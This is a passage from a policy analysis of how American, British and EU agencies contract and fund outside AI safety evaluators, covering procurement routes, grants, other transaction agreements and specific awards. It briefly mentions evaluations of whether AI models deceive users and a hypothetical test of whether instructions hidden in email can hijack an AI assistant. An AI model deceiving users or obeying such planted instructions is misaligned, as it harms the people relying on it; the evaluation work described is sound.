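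At about the same time, NIST bought a set of cybersecurity tests for advanced AI models through a process that most safety organisations could not use. It gave Analygence, a Maryland company, a one-year order starting on 1 September 2025. The order was worth up to $2,095,338, of which NIST had obligated $813,700 by December, according to HigherGov's database page *1333ND24DNB770002-1333ND25FNB100145*. That first instalment was more than twice the value of SecureBio's whole order.

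Analygence had only one competitor for the order, which NIST placed through an existing set of contracts called Cybersecurity and Privacy Support Services (CAPSS). Only companies that already held a CAPSS contract could bid. NIST had received 14 bids in the earlier competition for those contracts. HigherGov lists another CAPSS contract with an ordering period that began in November 2023 and runs until November 2028. The AI Safety Institute was just being set up at the time of that competition, so a group that later specialised in testing AI models for hacking skills would have had little reason to apply, if it existed at all.

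NIST had also reserved CAPSS for small businesses. Under the Small Business Administration's rules, a small business must be organised for profit, so even a very small nonprofit does not qualify. A company founded in 2024 might have been small enough to qualify but would have missed the competition for a place.

Buying through an existing contract is easier because the agency has already checked the companies and agreed the general terms, and it can ask a short list for prices without advertising to the whole country. The rewritten rules also direct agencies to consider certain existing contracts, especially those awarded for use across government, before opening a new competition for commercial services. But a list drawn up for conventional cybersecurity work may leave out the people who know most about testing AI models, and the agency won't receive bids from them.

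Subcontracting is a partial remedy for outsiders. In its March 2025 notice about tests of AI research skills, NIST said that the winner of a small-business competition could pass on up to half of what the government paid it to firms outside the reserved category. A nonprofit could write the difficult tests while a small company held the contract, but the nonprofit would depend on that company for its share of the money and for access to the agency. HigherGov listed no subcontracts under the Analygence order.

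This case weakens the claim that ordinary contracts are open to any qualified bidder. The claim is true of new competitions, like the one for chemical and biological tests, but not of orders placed under a contract whose holders the agency chose years earlier. The larger of these two purchases was such an order.

### Grants and cooperative agreements

A grant suits a researcher who wants to choose the question. The researcher can usually publish the results without asking the agency, including a finding that a popular testing method does not work. The recipient normally owns what it produces, while the agency keeps a free licence to use it.

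The clearest American example in AI safety is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant programme launched in 2023 by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid part of the cost. The two planned to spend about $20 million on research into making machine-learning systems behave safely, including in conditions unlike those in their training. Researchers applied to NSF, which put the proposals through its usual scientific review.

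The arrangement let the philanthropy draw on NSF's reviewers and its standing with universities, and let NSF support more work than its own budget would have allowed. Researchers could apply through one familiar process without having to persuade a private donor separately. But the money came in rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF does not appear to have opened a third round, so the programme seems to have stopped making new awards, although some of its projects may still be running. A safety group that builds a team around a jointly funded programme can lose its main source of income if either funder loses interest.

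A cooperative agreement could suit work on a new method for measuring chemical risk, because government chemists know which steps a novice finds hardest and a nonprofit knows how to question a model. DTRA, the Pentagon agency that works against weapons of mass destruction, provides an example from outside AI. It offers grants and cooperative agreements under a single standing announcement and expects to make about 30 awards a year. A biosecurity group could apply under that kind of announcement if its AI project fitted one of the agency's topics.

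Grants have a serious weakness when an agency needs an answer quickly. A contract lets officials demand one by next month, but a researcher with a grant may reasonably prefer to spend two years improving the method. A grant can also carry political conditions, and the agency may be able to end it early.

### What the rules cost a small organisation

Critics object that a system formally open to everyone favours organisations with a contracts department. Before a nonprofit can bid, it has to register in SAM.gov, the government's database of suppliers. NIST warned in its March 2025 notice that registration could take several weeks, but it gave organisations only ten days to reply and asked them to include their registration details. An organisation that began registering when it saw the notice would probably not have finished in time. SecureBio had registered in March 2023, more than two years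 before it won its agreement.

Accounting can be a bigger obstacle. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable expenses, so the contractor needs a system that can assign each hour of work and share of the rent to the right project. A group funded by donations may never have needed one. It would have to buy the software and perhaps hire an accountant before it knew whether it would win a contract.

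The rules remove much of this burden for commercial services. Agencies may not use cost-reimbursement contracts to buy them, and the government's special Cost Accounting Standards do not normally apply, so a nonprofit can quote a fixed price and keep ordinary books. The limit for buying most commercial services under simplified procedures was also recently raised from $7.5 million, according to SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update*. APEX Accelerators, a network that the Defense Department helps to fund, offers free advice on bidding. It is aimed at small businesses, so a nonprofit would need to ask whether its local office can help.

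A fixed price is also risky, however, because the contractor must cover any overrun. Suppose a nonprofit quotes $300,000 for a set of biology questions that it expects two researchers to write in a year. Outside reviewers find that half the questions are flawed, and the researchers need four more months. Each researcher costs $150,000 a year, so the delay costs $100,000, which the nonprofit must raise from its donors. A large consultancy can spread such losses across hundreds of contracts.

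The danger is growing because fixed prices are now the default for federal contracts, and officials must justify some other types in writing, as GSA told its own buyers. One type of fixed-price contract fits research better. Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul* allows an agency to pay a fixed sum for an agreed amount of effort over a set period, usually to produce a report. The nonprofit is paid for the researchers' time even if the results disappoint. The agency may use this type only when it cannot otherwise define the work clearly, which is often true of a new safety test.

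Grants have different paperwork from contracts. Recipients have to follow government-wide guidance on administration, costs and audits, but a 2024 revision eased the rules for small organisations. It let those without a negotiated overhead rate charge up to 15% of most direct costs for overhead without documenting each item. It also raised the threshold for a special federal audit to $1 million of federal money spent in a year. A nonprofit with a single $300,000 grant would not need that audit, but it would still have to keep records and show that it had spent the money properly.

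These concessions address the objection about accounting better than the one about time. Someone still has to watch for notices, read the amendments and write a quotation that may not be accepted, and in a group of five that person is probably also a researcher. The agency can help by giving bidders more time to reply, as NIST eventually did for its chemical and biological tests. A safety organisation that might want government work should register well before it finds a notice it wants to answer.

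## How Britain and the European Union pay outside researchers

Britain is a fair test of whether ordinary contracts and grants suffice, because UK AISI has had enough money to use them. Since January 2024 its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has bought AI safety work from nonprofits, consultancies, a Canadian institute and a national laboratory. The contracts range from about £44,000 to £10.5 million, and small organisations won several of them. DSIT used general purchasing rules, without anything like an American other transaction. But it skipped competition more than once with little explanation, and it announced two awards only after the scheduled end of the work.

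### The routes

The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, governs most new public purchases. By default, a department advertises the work and anyone may bid, either in a single round or in a multi-stage process that the department designs. It may award a contract directly to one supplier only on grounds that the Act lists, such as extreme urgency or technical reasons that leave no reasonable alternative. Before signing, it must publish a transparency notice that gives its grounds, so that a rival who could do the work can object. It then normally announces the award and waits eight working days, during which a legal challenge can stop it from signing.

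A department can also buy through a system that another part of government has set up. UK AISI has relied heavily on a dynamic purchasing system for artificial intelligence, created by the Crown Commercial Service, a central buying agency. Suppliers can join this list at any time while it is open if they meet its basic conditions. DSIT invites suppliers on the list to bid, then "calls off" a contract with the winner on terms mostly fixed in advance. The system is older than the 2023 Act, so its orders still follow the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. An order form that DSIT (2025) drew up last December with the research institute RAND Europe therefore refers to the old regulations.

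Procurement law does not apply to grants, because the department buys nothing with them. The government has its own standards for awarding and monitoring grants.

### A list that newcomers can join

NIST placed its largest known order for AI cyber tests with a company from a closed group of contract holders chosen years earlier. The British list avoids this problem, at least in law, because a safety organisation founded last year can apply to join and bid for the next contract.

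The largest award to an outside research group suggests that the bidding was open in practice. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a £5 million contract, signed on 1 July 2025, for research and tests on advanced models' ability to hack and to act without supervision. Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and "social value", meaning wider benefits to society, for 10%. DSIT had first estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million and did not explain why it doubled.

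On the official form, DSIT had to classify this as an award without a published call for competition, because a call-off needs no public advertisement. Despite this classification, other groups were allowed to bid, though a group that had never heard of the list would not have seen the invitation.

Earlier contests were smaller. In July 2024 Deloitte beat three rivals for a £400,000 contract to build automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). In January 2025 RAND Europe won £692,955 for what DSIT (2025) called human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people of differing skill carry out a cyberattack.

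Contracting through the list can be quick, but it isn't always. Bids to administer a fund for outside evaluations closed on 9 October 2024, and DSIT (2025) chose a small company called Smarter Society twelve days later. Bids for a set of hacking tests had closed that August, but the work did not start until December, which DSIT blamed on "unforeseen delays in contracting".

### Whose name is on the contract

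Rethink Priorities UK, a company registered in Eastbourne, won the £5 million contract. Its parent brand is a research nonprofit that says its own programmes cover global health, animal welfare, surveys and "worldview investigations" that include AI. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network is not an obvious fit with those programmes. However, Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* also offers fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organisation lends a newer project its legal status and handles its money and administration, so Rethink Priorities may have signed on behalf of someone else.

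One candidate is Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their users. Apollo has described itself as a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, and it reported that UK AISI had contracted it to develop tests for deception. The British notices for early 2024 list Rethink Priorities, not Apollo, as the supplier of such tests, so Apollo probably did the work under its sponsor's name. Apollo's *18-month update* (2024) reported an expanded partnership with UK AISI and a plan to leave Rethink Priorities in early 2025. Apollo seems to have left later than planned, because it did not announce the move until January 2026. If so, Rethink Priorities was still its sponsor when DSIT signed the £5 million contract.

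Crystal Peak is another candidate, and a better fit for the cyber half of the work. DSIT (2024) lists it as Rethink Priorities' key subcontractor in the order form for the delayed hacking tests. The notice for the £5 million contract mentions neither group. An organisation other than the one that signed probably does at least some of the work, but the public record does not establish which.

A host solves some of the problems that keep small American groups out of government contracting. It already has accounts, insurance and someone who understands a 30-page order form, so three researchers with a good test can start work without setting up their own administration.

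The drawback is that outsiders cannot check who is being paid. Apollo has since become a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits while pursuing a stated mission. Apollo Research (2026) said it had raised money from investors, would sell tools for monitoring AI agents and would continue to evaluate models with their developers. If Apollo did hold part of the British contract, DSIT would have had to manage a possible organisational conflict of interest. The public cannot tell from the notice whether that conflict arose.

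### Awards without a competition

DSIT gave Rethink Priorities two contracts without competition when UK AISI was about two months old. Both started on 8 January 2024. One, for test suites, was worth £155,011.76. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* explains only that no other supplier could provide the services "owing to technical reasons". The other, for forecasting AI developments and risks, was worth £44,134, according to Contracts Finder (2024), the government's website for smaller contracts.

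By the end of March both contracts had grown by exactly half, the first to £232,517.64 (DSIT, 2024) and the second to £66,201. The 2015 regulations generally allowed a buyer to add necessary work without a new competition as long as the price rose by no more than 50%, so DSIT appears to have gone up to the limit. This may have been sensible, because a new institute needed tests quickly and few groups could write them. But DSIT didn't make that argument in public, so a rival would have had little reasoning to dispute.

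DSIT gave a much fuller explanation for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by experts from many countries. In April 2025 it published its intention to pay Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, £720,000 to hire and manage the writers until March 2026. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) gives the reasons. Ministers had appointed Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, to chair the report. The writers had to be accountable to him, and employing them through his institute would make that accountability direct. DSIT also cited Mila's expertise and its work on the earlier editions.

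A competitor could at least dispute those reasons, for example by arguing that any university can put writers on a payroll and tell them to report to Bengio. The weak point is that ministers created the need for Mila when they chose its founder as chair. Even so, the notice appeared eight days before the earliest possible signing date, which is how the Act is supposed to work.

In October 2025 DSIT paid SaferAI, a nonprofit in Paris, £63,542.92 to review UK AISI's own methods of assessing risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), a notice whose title is apparently a data-entry error, again explains the decision only briefly, as "absence of competition for technical reason". UK AISI deserves credit for paying an outsider to look for faults in its work, but it chose the outsider itself, and several other groups could probably have done the review.

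### When the public finds out

Most of the notices appeared within about seven weeks of signing or the start of work, and some appeared beforehand.

| Supplier | Work | Value | Route | Signed or began | First notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Test suites | £155,012, later £232,518 | Direct award | 8 January 2024 | 15 February 2024 |
| Deloitte | Chemical and biological tests | £400,000 | Call-off | 2 July 2024 | 2 July 2024 |
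| Smarter Society | Running an evaluation fund | £2.3 million | Call-off | 21 October 2024 | 9 October 2025 |
| Rethink Priorities | Hacking tests | £545,000 | Call-off | 3 December 2024 | 2 October 2025 |
| RAND Europe | Cyber uplift studies | £692,955 | Call-off | 23 January 2025 | 13 March 2025 |
| Mila | International AI Safety Report | £720,000 | Direct award | 15 May 2025 (planned) | 23 April 2025 |
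| Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy research | £5 million | Call-off | 1 July 2025 | 3 July 2025 |
| SaferAI | Review of risk methods | £63,543 | Direct award | 2 October 2025 | 2 October 2025 |
| RAND Europe | AI in critical infrastructure | £348,959 | Call-off | 5 January 2026 | 29 January 2026 |
| National Physical Laboratory | Centre for AI Measurement | £10.5 million | Direct award | 21 January 2026 | 7 January 2026 |

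The two exceptions are serious. DSIT (2025) disclosed the hacking tests ten months after the award and two days after the contract's end date. It also filed them under "Surveillance system", where few AI researchers would look. The notice about Smarter Society came almost a year after the award and six months after the contract was due to finish. A group relying on that notice would have learned of the evaluation fund too late to apply or to ask how it chose its recipients.

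UK AISI wanted the fund under the Smarter Society contract to "massively increase" its stock of tests from outside groups. If the administrator paid those groups, DSIT need not have named them in any notice. In December 2024 DSIT also hired the consultancy Capgemini for £1.875 million as a "Strategic Business Partner" to help it find and contract evaluators. DSIT (2025) justified this by the need for "flexibility and pace". Intermediaries can spare a small nonprofit a lot of paperwork, but they also make part of the spending harder to trace.

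### What a contract asks of the supplier

RAND Europe's contract on critical infrastructure is among the most detailed that DSIT has published. UK AISI wanted to know how sectors such as energy and water were adopting AI, and how regulators could monitor the risks. The contract was worth £348,959, about £1,000 below the maximum budget in the specification (DSIT, 2026). The work ran for six months from January 2026 and had five deliverables, starting with a schedule and a list of risks and ending with a toolkit for regulators. DSIT linked payment to these deliverables and did not promise to spend the full budget.

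RAND Europe had to send written updates every week and answer queries within two working days. DSIT would not pay for extra drafting, even if it asked for many rounds of changes. RAND Europe also had to guarantee the accuracy of its findings, which is a demanding requirement for research in such a young field.

A safety organisation would worry more about the ownership terms. DSIT owns the intellectual property in everything RAND Europe delivers and makes the final decision on whether and how to publish it. RAND Europe had to prepare one version for the public and another with the sensitive parts left in. Some control is reasonable, because a map of weak points in the water supply could help an attacker, but the clause also lets DSIT withhold a finding because it is embarrassing. Under the usual American data clause, by contrast, a contractor can normally publish unless the contract provides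 otherwise.

Suppliers can negotiate better terms. In a contract with Faculty, a London AI company, DSIT kept ownership of the results but gave the company a permanent licence to reuse them (DSIT, 2024). Faculty must tell UK AISI before each reuse, and UK AISI can refuse with reasonable justification. A nonprofit that hopes to reuse its work in later tests should ask for at least these rights.

The order for hacking tests shows how short the commitment can be. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system to find hidden text. DSIT ordered four months of work and provided for two more. Because it had not yet confirmed its budget for the financial year beginning in April 2025, it added a clause that let either side end the contract on 31 March with a month's notice. Those terms would have made it very hard for Rethink Priorities to offer a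 researcher a permanent job.

DSIT relaxed its standard terms where they did not fit. It normally required £5 million of employers' liability insurance but accepted $2 million of cover from the American nonprofit, and it dropped the clauses on guarantees and financial difficulties. The terms were evidently negotiable, although a newcomer might not have known to ask for changes.

### What a grant asks instead

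UK AISI's Challenge Fund offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project to researchers anywhere in the world. Stotles' *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, a copy of the official notice, states that the institute is mainly interested in its priority research areas but welcomes other ideas for developing AI safely, so an applicant could propose a problem UK AISI had not thought of. RAND Europe, in contrast, had to answer DSIT's question but could propose its own method.

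A British government grant normally covers the eligible costs of a project that the recipient has designed. As in the United States, the recipient usually keeps the intellectual property and can publish. It has to show that it spent the money on the agreed purpose, may have to repay the rest, and cannot build up a surplus to cover the months between projects. Under a fixed-price contract, a supplier that finishes early can keep the part of the price it did not spend.

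The grants have since become larger. UK AISI (2026) announced in February that its Alignment Project, which supports research on making advanced AI systems behave as people intend, would fund 60 projects and that total funding had reached £27 million. That would average £450,000 per project if all the money went to those 60, though some may be for later rounds. Recipients depend on several funders staying interested, as they do in the National Science Foundation's jointly funded programme. The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI and Microsoft, and some of its funders also build the systems under study.

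Neither instrument has made its recipients financially secure. At the end of 2024 Apollo had income from governments, developers and donors, but only enough money in hand for about nine months, and its leaders complained that fundraising was taking them away from technical work.

### A centre for measurement

The Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory is the nearest British equivalent to an FFRDC, a research centre that American agencies sponsor under special rules. The laboratory is Britain's national measurement institute, like NIST in the United States. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) announced the direct award of the contract on 7 January, and the parties signed it on 21 January, after the standstill period. The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030 and is worth £10.5 million before tax, or about £2.6 million a year.

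The centre is supposed to develop ways of testing AI systems, especially highly capable ones, help companies create products for checking AI, and share what it learns. Four years of funding let it hire permanent staff and work on long-term problems that a group on six-month contracts could not plan for, such as whether two laboratories that run the same test get the same result.

DSIT gave technical reasons and the "lack of reasonable alternatives" as its grounds, without elaborating. The claim is plausible for the science of measurement, since Britain has only one institute with this role. It is less convincing for helping industry, which universities and several companies could do. A second DSIT notice sets modest performance targets of at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint projects or industry events in total. The 2023 Act requires DSIT to publish an assessment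 against such targets every year, so outsiders will eventually be able to see whether the centre met them, though they will learn less about whether its tests are good.

This award shows that a department can set up a long-term centre with an ordinary service contract. But because the government owns the laboratory, the award is little evidence of whether Britain would trust a private nonprofit with a similar role.

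### The agency outside the rules

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science and has its own programme on AI safety, is exempt from the Procurement Act for all its purchases. Its founding law of 2022 exempted it from the earlier regulations, and the 2023 Act kept the exemption. Freedom of information law does not cover ARIA either. Other public bodies are exempt from the Procurement Act only for particular kinds of contract, such as some research services intended to benefit the public.

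Ministers wanted ARIA to be able to back an unusual idea quickly, without writing a specification and inviting bids. ARIA's exemption from the ordinary rules is some evidence that those rules are not enough, since the government evidently thought they would slow this kind of work down. UK AISI has managed without an exemption, but it has mostly bought tests and studies that it could describe in advance.

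### The European Union's tender

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It needs tests that would stand up if a developer disputed them. In July 2025 it launched an ordinary open tender for technical assistance on AI safety, worth up to about €9.1 million in total.

The Office divided the work into six lots. Five each covered one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI systems; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. A group of biologists could therefore bid for the weapons lot without expertise in manipulation. The lots averaged roughly €1.5 million, enough to support a team for some time.

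Conflicts of interest matter more in the EU than in Britain, because the Commission is a regulator as well as a buyer. Under the EU's general financial rules, it can turn down a bidder whose other interests might harm its performance of the contract. The AI Act goes further for formal evaluations of a model, requiring any expert the Commission appoints to carry one out to be independent of AI providers. An evaluator that earns much of its income from developers might therefore be allowed to build tests but not to conduct these evaluations. This could be a problem, because the groups with the most experience of unreleased models often gained it by working for the companies that made them.

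The EU also funds research through grants, mainly under its Horizon Europe programme, and recipients own their results. A standard collaborative project needs at least three organisations from different countries, and the Commission aims to sign grant agreements within eight months of the application deadline. The partner requirement and the timetable suit a network of universities much better than a five-person group that has found a danger in a newly released model.

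### What an American agency could copy

The £5 million contract alone was worth more than twice the $3 million ceiling that NIST set for five organisations over five years. It would have taken over 40% of the 2026 funding of NIST's AI centre. Eighteen groups may have bid because the list was open or because the contract was large, and the notices do not show which. The notices are evidence of who can get a contract and how, but not of whether the tests worked or which instrument produces the best research.

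American agencies could copy the open list more easily than the budget. They can already write "on-ramps" into contracts with several holders so that new suppliers can join later, and GSA has done so for some of its large ones. If NIST's cybersecurity contracts had taken in new holders every year, including nonprofits, a specialist in AI hacking tests might have been able to bid in 2025. NIST would have had to drop the small-business restriction that kept nonprofits out, but it would not have needed a new kind of legal instrument.

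## The case for other transaction agreements

Under an other transaction (OT) agreement, the agency and its partner largely write the terms themselves. Supporters argue that OTs can attract organisations that an open list or a larger budget would not, because these organisations object more to the conditions of a government contract than to the price.

A nonprofit might have spent $1 million of its donors' money on secret questions that test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Under the FAR's usual data clause, it might fear losing control of every question it adds. Under an OT, it could agree to let the agency run the questions but not pass them to other departments or developers. It could also keep ownership of the new questions, receive some of the money in advance, and limit what the agency does with the results. The agency could ask for something in return, such as three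 months to warn developers before the nonprofit publishes.

The parties to an OT can negotiate ownership and data rights from the start. Contracting officers can also vary some FAR clauses, but they start from the standard text and may need permission to depart from it. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026), an article for defence contractors about the annual defence act, treats the flexibility of OTs as a reason for commercial companies, from the largest to small startups, to consider defence work.

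### Where the power comes from

Congress has given different agencies different powers to make OTs.

The Defense Department has two powers to make other transaction agreements. The older, from 1989, covers basic, applied and advanced research (10 U.S.C. 4021). The department uses it through bodies such as DARPA (its advanced research agency) and the Defense Innovation Unit, which looks for commercial technology with military uses. Under this power the department may pay in advance, despite a general rule against paying for work before receiving it. For five years, nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to force the department to release a proposal, or a business plan or technical information that the applicant submitted in confidence. A safety organisation could therefore describe an unpublished test in its proposal with less risk that it will leak into a developer's training data.

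The drawback is that the department's contribution must not exceed what the other parties provide, where the department considers this practicable. A nonprofit that wanted $300,000 might have to raise another $300,000 from donors.

In 2017, Congress told the defence secretary to establish a preference for OTs in science, technology and prototyping programmes where the secretary considered it appropriate. In December 2021, it repealed a condition that had limited research OTs to cases where a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement was not feasible or appropriate.

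The Pentagon's second authority (10 U.S.C. 4022) covers prototypes and has no presumption of equal funding. The energy department has its own authority under 42 U.S.C. 7256 and is now using it for a large AI programme.

### A prototype agreement, step by step

Suppose the Pentagon plans to give its supply officers an AI assistant that reads their email, and a nonprofit offers to build a test of whether instructions hidden in an email can hijack the assistant.

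Officials must first decide whether the project is a prototype. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines the term broadly enough to include a proof of concept, a process, or a pilot that applies commercial technology to defence. A new method of testing would probably qualify, but running a finished test every month for five years would look more like a routine service. The project must also be directly relevant to making the department's personnel more effective or improving its systems, so a general study of AI risk might not qualify.

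The project must then meet one of four conditions. The easiest for a safety organisation to meet is that at least one "nonprofit research institution" or nontraditional defence contractor (broadly, one that has not recently done defence work under the full Cost Accounting Standards) takes part to a significant extent. The other three are that all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors, that outside sources pay at least a third of the cost, and that a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

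The statute does not define "nonprofit research institution" or "significant extent", so a group that mainly campaigns for regulation may not qualify. A nonprofit that does qualify has some bargaining power even with large defence companies, because a company could avoid the cost share by bringing it in as a partner. On a $900,000 project, that would save the company $300,000 of outside money. The nonprofit would want to make sure it had real work to do.

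Where a cost share applies, money a participant spent before the agreement took effect normally does not count toward it. An official can make a written exception for costs the participant reasonably incurred during negotiations in anticipation of the agreement.

The department must use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable" but does not have to follow the FAR's procedures. As the law stood in December 2024, a project expected to cost the department more than $100 million also needed a written decision from the head of the contracting office or of certain agencies. For projects above $500 million, the department had to tell Congress 30 days in advance. The email test would cost far less than either amount.

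The two sides next agree what the nonprofit will deliver and when the department will pay. The department might pay $100,000 for a design, $150,000 for a working test, and $50,000 for a trial with real supply officers. These milestone payments depend on results, so the nonprofit does not have to account for every hour. But it bears the extra cost if a milestone takes longer than planned, as it would under a fixed-price contract.

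If the prototype succeeds, the department may award a follow-on production contract or OT without a new competition, provided it chose the original participants competitively. It can do so even if it didn't mention a follow-on in the original request for proposals. "Production" includes sustaining or implementing the results, so the nonprofit might then test every AI assistant the department buys. Congress has been expanding this authority. Nextgov reports that the department can now award the same kind of follow-on to the winner of an openly competed commercial solutions opening, in which companies offer commercial answers to a problem the department describes.

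For a small organisation, the follow-on award may be the best reason to accept an OT, since a $300,000 pilot could lead to years of steady work. But a group that skipped the pilot because it was too small, or that did not yet exist, could miss the much larger award that followed. Ordinary contracts can shut out newcomers in much the same way, as NIST's closed list of cybersecurity contractors did.

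### The awards to OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known prototype OTs in AI went to developers. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement with an announced value of $200 million to develop prototypes of advanced AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains", according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 when it made the award, or 1% of the announced value. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* gives the same two figures for Anthropic, which received its award in July.

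The $200 million was a ceiling. An agency that doesn't know whether a prototype will work has good reason to pay for a first stage and decide about the rest later. It may also lack the money for later stages, because each year's research funding depends on Congress. These two factors probably explain most of the gap, although HigherGov gives no reason for it.

The gap remained at the end of March 2026. By then, the end date HigherGov listed for OpenAI's award had moved from June 2026 to June 2027, but the potential value was $1,999,999, only a dollar more than at the start. That value suggests that the award included no priced options for the other $198 million. The Pentagon may have planned to negotiate further work as it went along, or to pay for it through other agreements. The entry for Anthropic dates from August 2025, too early to show whether it received more.

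These awards are some evidence for the supporters' case. Both followed an open competition, and the Pentagon counted both companies as nontraditional participants and exempted the agreements from the Cost Accounting Standards. Two leading developers signed agreements with a department whose usual contracts might have required them to overhaul their accounting. But the awards don't show that either company would have refused a FAR contract, and the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use shows that the parties can still disagree about terms they have negotiated.

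OpenAI can treat a first payment of $2 million, 1% of its award's ceiling, as a trial. But a ten-person safety nonprofit with a $3 million ceiling would receive only $30,000 at the same rate, and could not hire anyone on that basis.

### What the energy department puts in its agreements

The energy department is using OTs on a much larger scale in the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. In 2026 it selected 278 projects for potential awards, in fields including nuclear energy, quantum computing and materials science. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to Wagner, a lawyer at the firm Covington who advises government contractors. In all, 13 nonprofits and 157 companies are taking part.

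Any for-profit organisation must negotiate an OT if it receives an award, or a subaward from a laboratory, university or nonprofit. Nonprofits are not required to do so and may well receive grants or cooperative agreements, which the department already uses for research, though it could presumably offer them OTs as well. A nonprofit that leads a project with a company could therefore have one kind of agreement while the company has another, and it would then need to check that their terms on data and inventions are compatible.

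Genesis is about using AI in science, so few of the 13 are likely to be AI safety organisations. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) is still useful to such organisations, because it gives the department's starting text and most negotiated OTs never become public. An awardee is paid either by milestone or by reimbursement of its costs. It takes one of two patent appendices, standard or simplified, and one of two data appendices, open or proprietary. That makes eight combinations before any changes to the text. The standard patent terms come from a federal clause that generally lets an awardee keep title to its inventions while the government receives a free licence.

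In the milestone version, the awardee cannot ask for payment until the department has accepted the work, received all required reports and checked that the awardee met the agreed criteria. The department should accept or reject each deliverable within ten business days and must not withhold acceptance unreasonably. It then has 30 days to pay. After six months it decides whether to continue the project, and it may end the agreement if the awardee misses a milestone deadline.

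These terms are demanding for a group without reserves. If two researchers cost $150,000 a year each and the first milestone takes three months, the nonprofit will have spent $75,000 before it can submit the work. Waiting another six weeks or so for acceptance and payment would bring the total to about $111,000. The reimbursement version would probably suit the nonprofit better, though it would need accounts that show what each project cost. Neither version pays in advance, as the Pentagon may do for research. An OT allows generous payment terms, but the agency has to agree to them.

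Other clauses would matter to a safety organisation in particular:

- The department publishes the awardee's scientific and technical reports online unless they contain patentable material or protected data. This is good for openness, but a nonprofit that had found a way to make a model give weapons advice would need to settle how to protect that finding before it filed a report.
- The awardee must have a policy on conflicts of interest that covers organisational conflicts as well as personal ones. It has to disclose any conflict it discovers, and the two sides then work out a remedy together. An evaluator that also sells services to developers could probably take part on those terms.
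- Foreign organisations are ineligible, and all work must take place in the United States, unless the department grants a waiver. An American group with a few researchers in London would need one for their share of the work.
- The awardee must warrant, to the best of its knowledge and after reasonable diligence, that the data and AI artefacts it uses do not infringe anyone's intellectual property. A tester that uses a developer's model has little means of knowing what the developer trained it on, and would be wise to ask for an exception.

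Before each payment, the awardee must also disclose any inventions it has made under the agreement, and each year it must list everyone who works on the project. These requirements are reasonable for an agency spending public money on sensitive research, but they add up to a good deal of paperwork for an organisation that expected to avoid it.

### Whether NIST could make one

NIST's AI centre has no founding statute, so it would have to rely on NIST's own power to make OTs. Since August 2022, the U.S. Code has authorised NIST to enter into "other transactions" for its work, on terms it considers appropriate (15 U.S.C. 272(b)(4)). The code's section on NIST's AI standards, as reproduced by FindLaw, contains a similar power. Neither provision requires a prototype, a particular kind of participant or a cost share, so on paper NIST has more freedom than the Pentagon.

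NIST's *Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2026), a template for awards made without competition, also lets staff choose between a grant, a cooperative agreement and an OT. Nonprofits and foreign organisations are eligible by default. For an award lasting several years, NIST will usually fund only the first year and does not commit to funding later years. The template applies the government-wide grant rules on overhead costs to all three instruments, so an OT that began with this form might end up looking much like a grant unless NIST staff negotiated different terms.

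NIST seems to have used OTs for semiconductor research. Its terms for a 2025 call for chip projects require recipients to have controls for monitoring "other transaction accounts". They also require that an American entity own or co-own any resulting inventions for a period of years, and that NIST approve the key people before research begins. These conditions come partly from the law that funded the chip programme, so they would not automatically apply to AI testing.

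NIST's AI centre does not appear to have announced an OT with an outside evaluator. OpenMined and Scale AI have CRADAs, and SecureBio has an order under a basic ordering agreement. The centre may have other agreements it has not publicised. The 2022 law requires the commerce secretary to report to Congress every year on when and for what purpose NIST used its OT authority, according to a copy of the provision on CustomsMobile, so those reports would be the best place to look for an OT with an evaluator.

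The authority exists, so the obstacles are more likely to be money and habit. An agency still needs funds to pay a nonprofit under an OT, and a small centre may prefer instruments its contracting office already knows. NIST bought its chemical and biological tests in about sixteen weeks under simplified FAR procedures. An OT might have given the winners better terms on data, but a first attempt might not have been quicker.

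Three bills drafted in 2026 would give the centre a founding statute, and they would affect its OTs mainly through where they put it and how much it could spend:

| Bill | Where the centre would sit | Authorised funding |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House discussion draft, June) | Under the commerce secretary, without express mention of NIST as its home | $100 million a year for three years |
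| AI Security and Innovation Act (House draft, June) | In NIST | $20 million a year for six years |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate, February) | In NIST | |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would help outside evaluators most if Congress appropriated the full amount, which is between six and seven times the centre's 2026 funding. But its section on the centre grants no OT power. If the secretary set up the centre outside NIST, the centre's lawyers would have to determine whether it could still use NIST's OT power.

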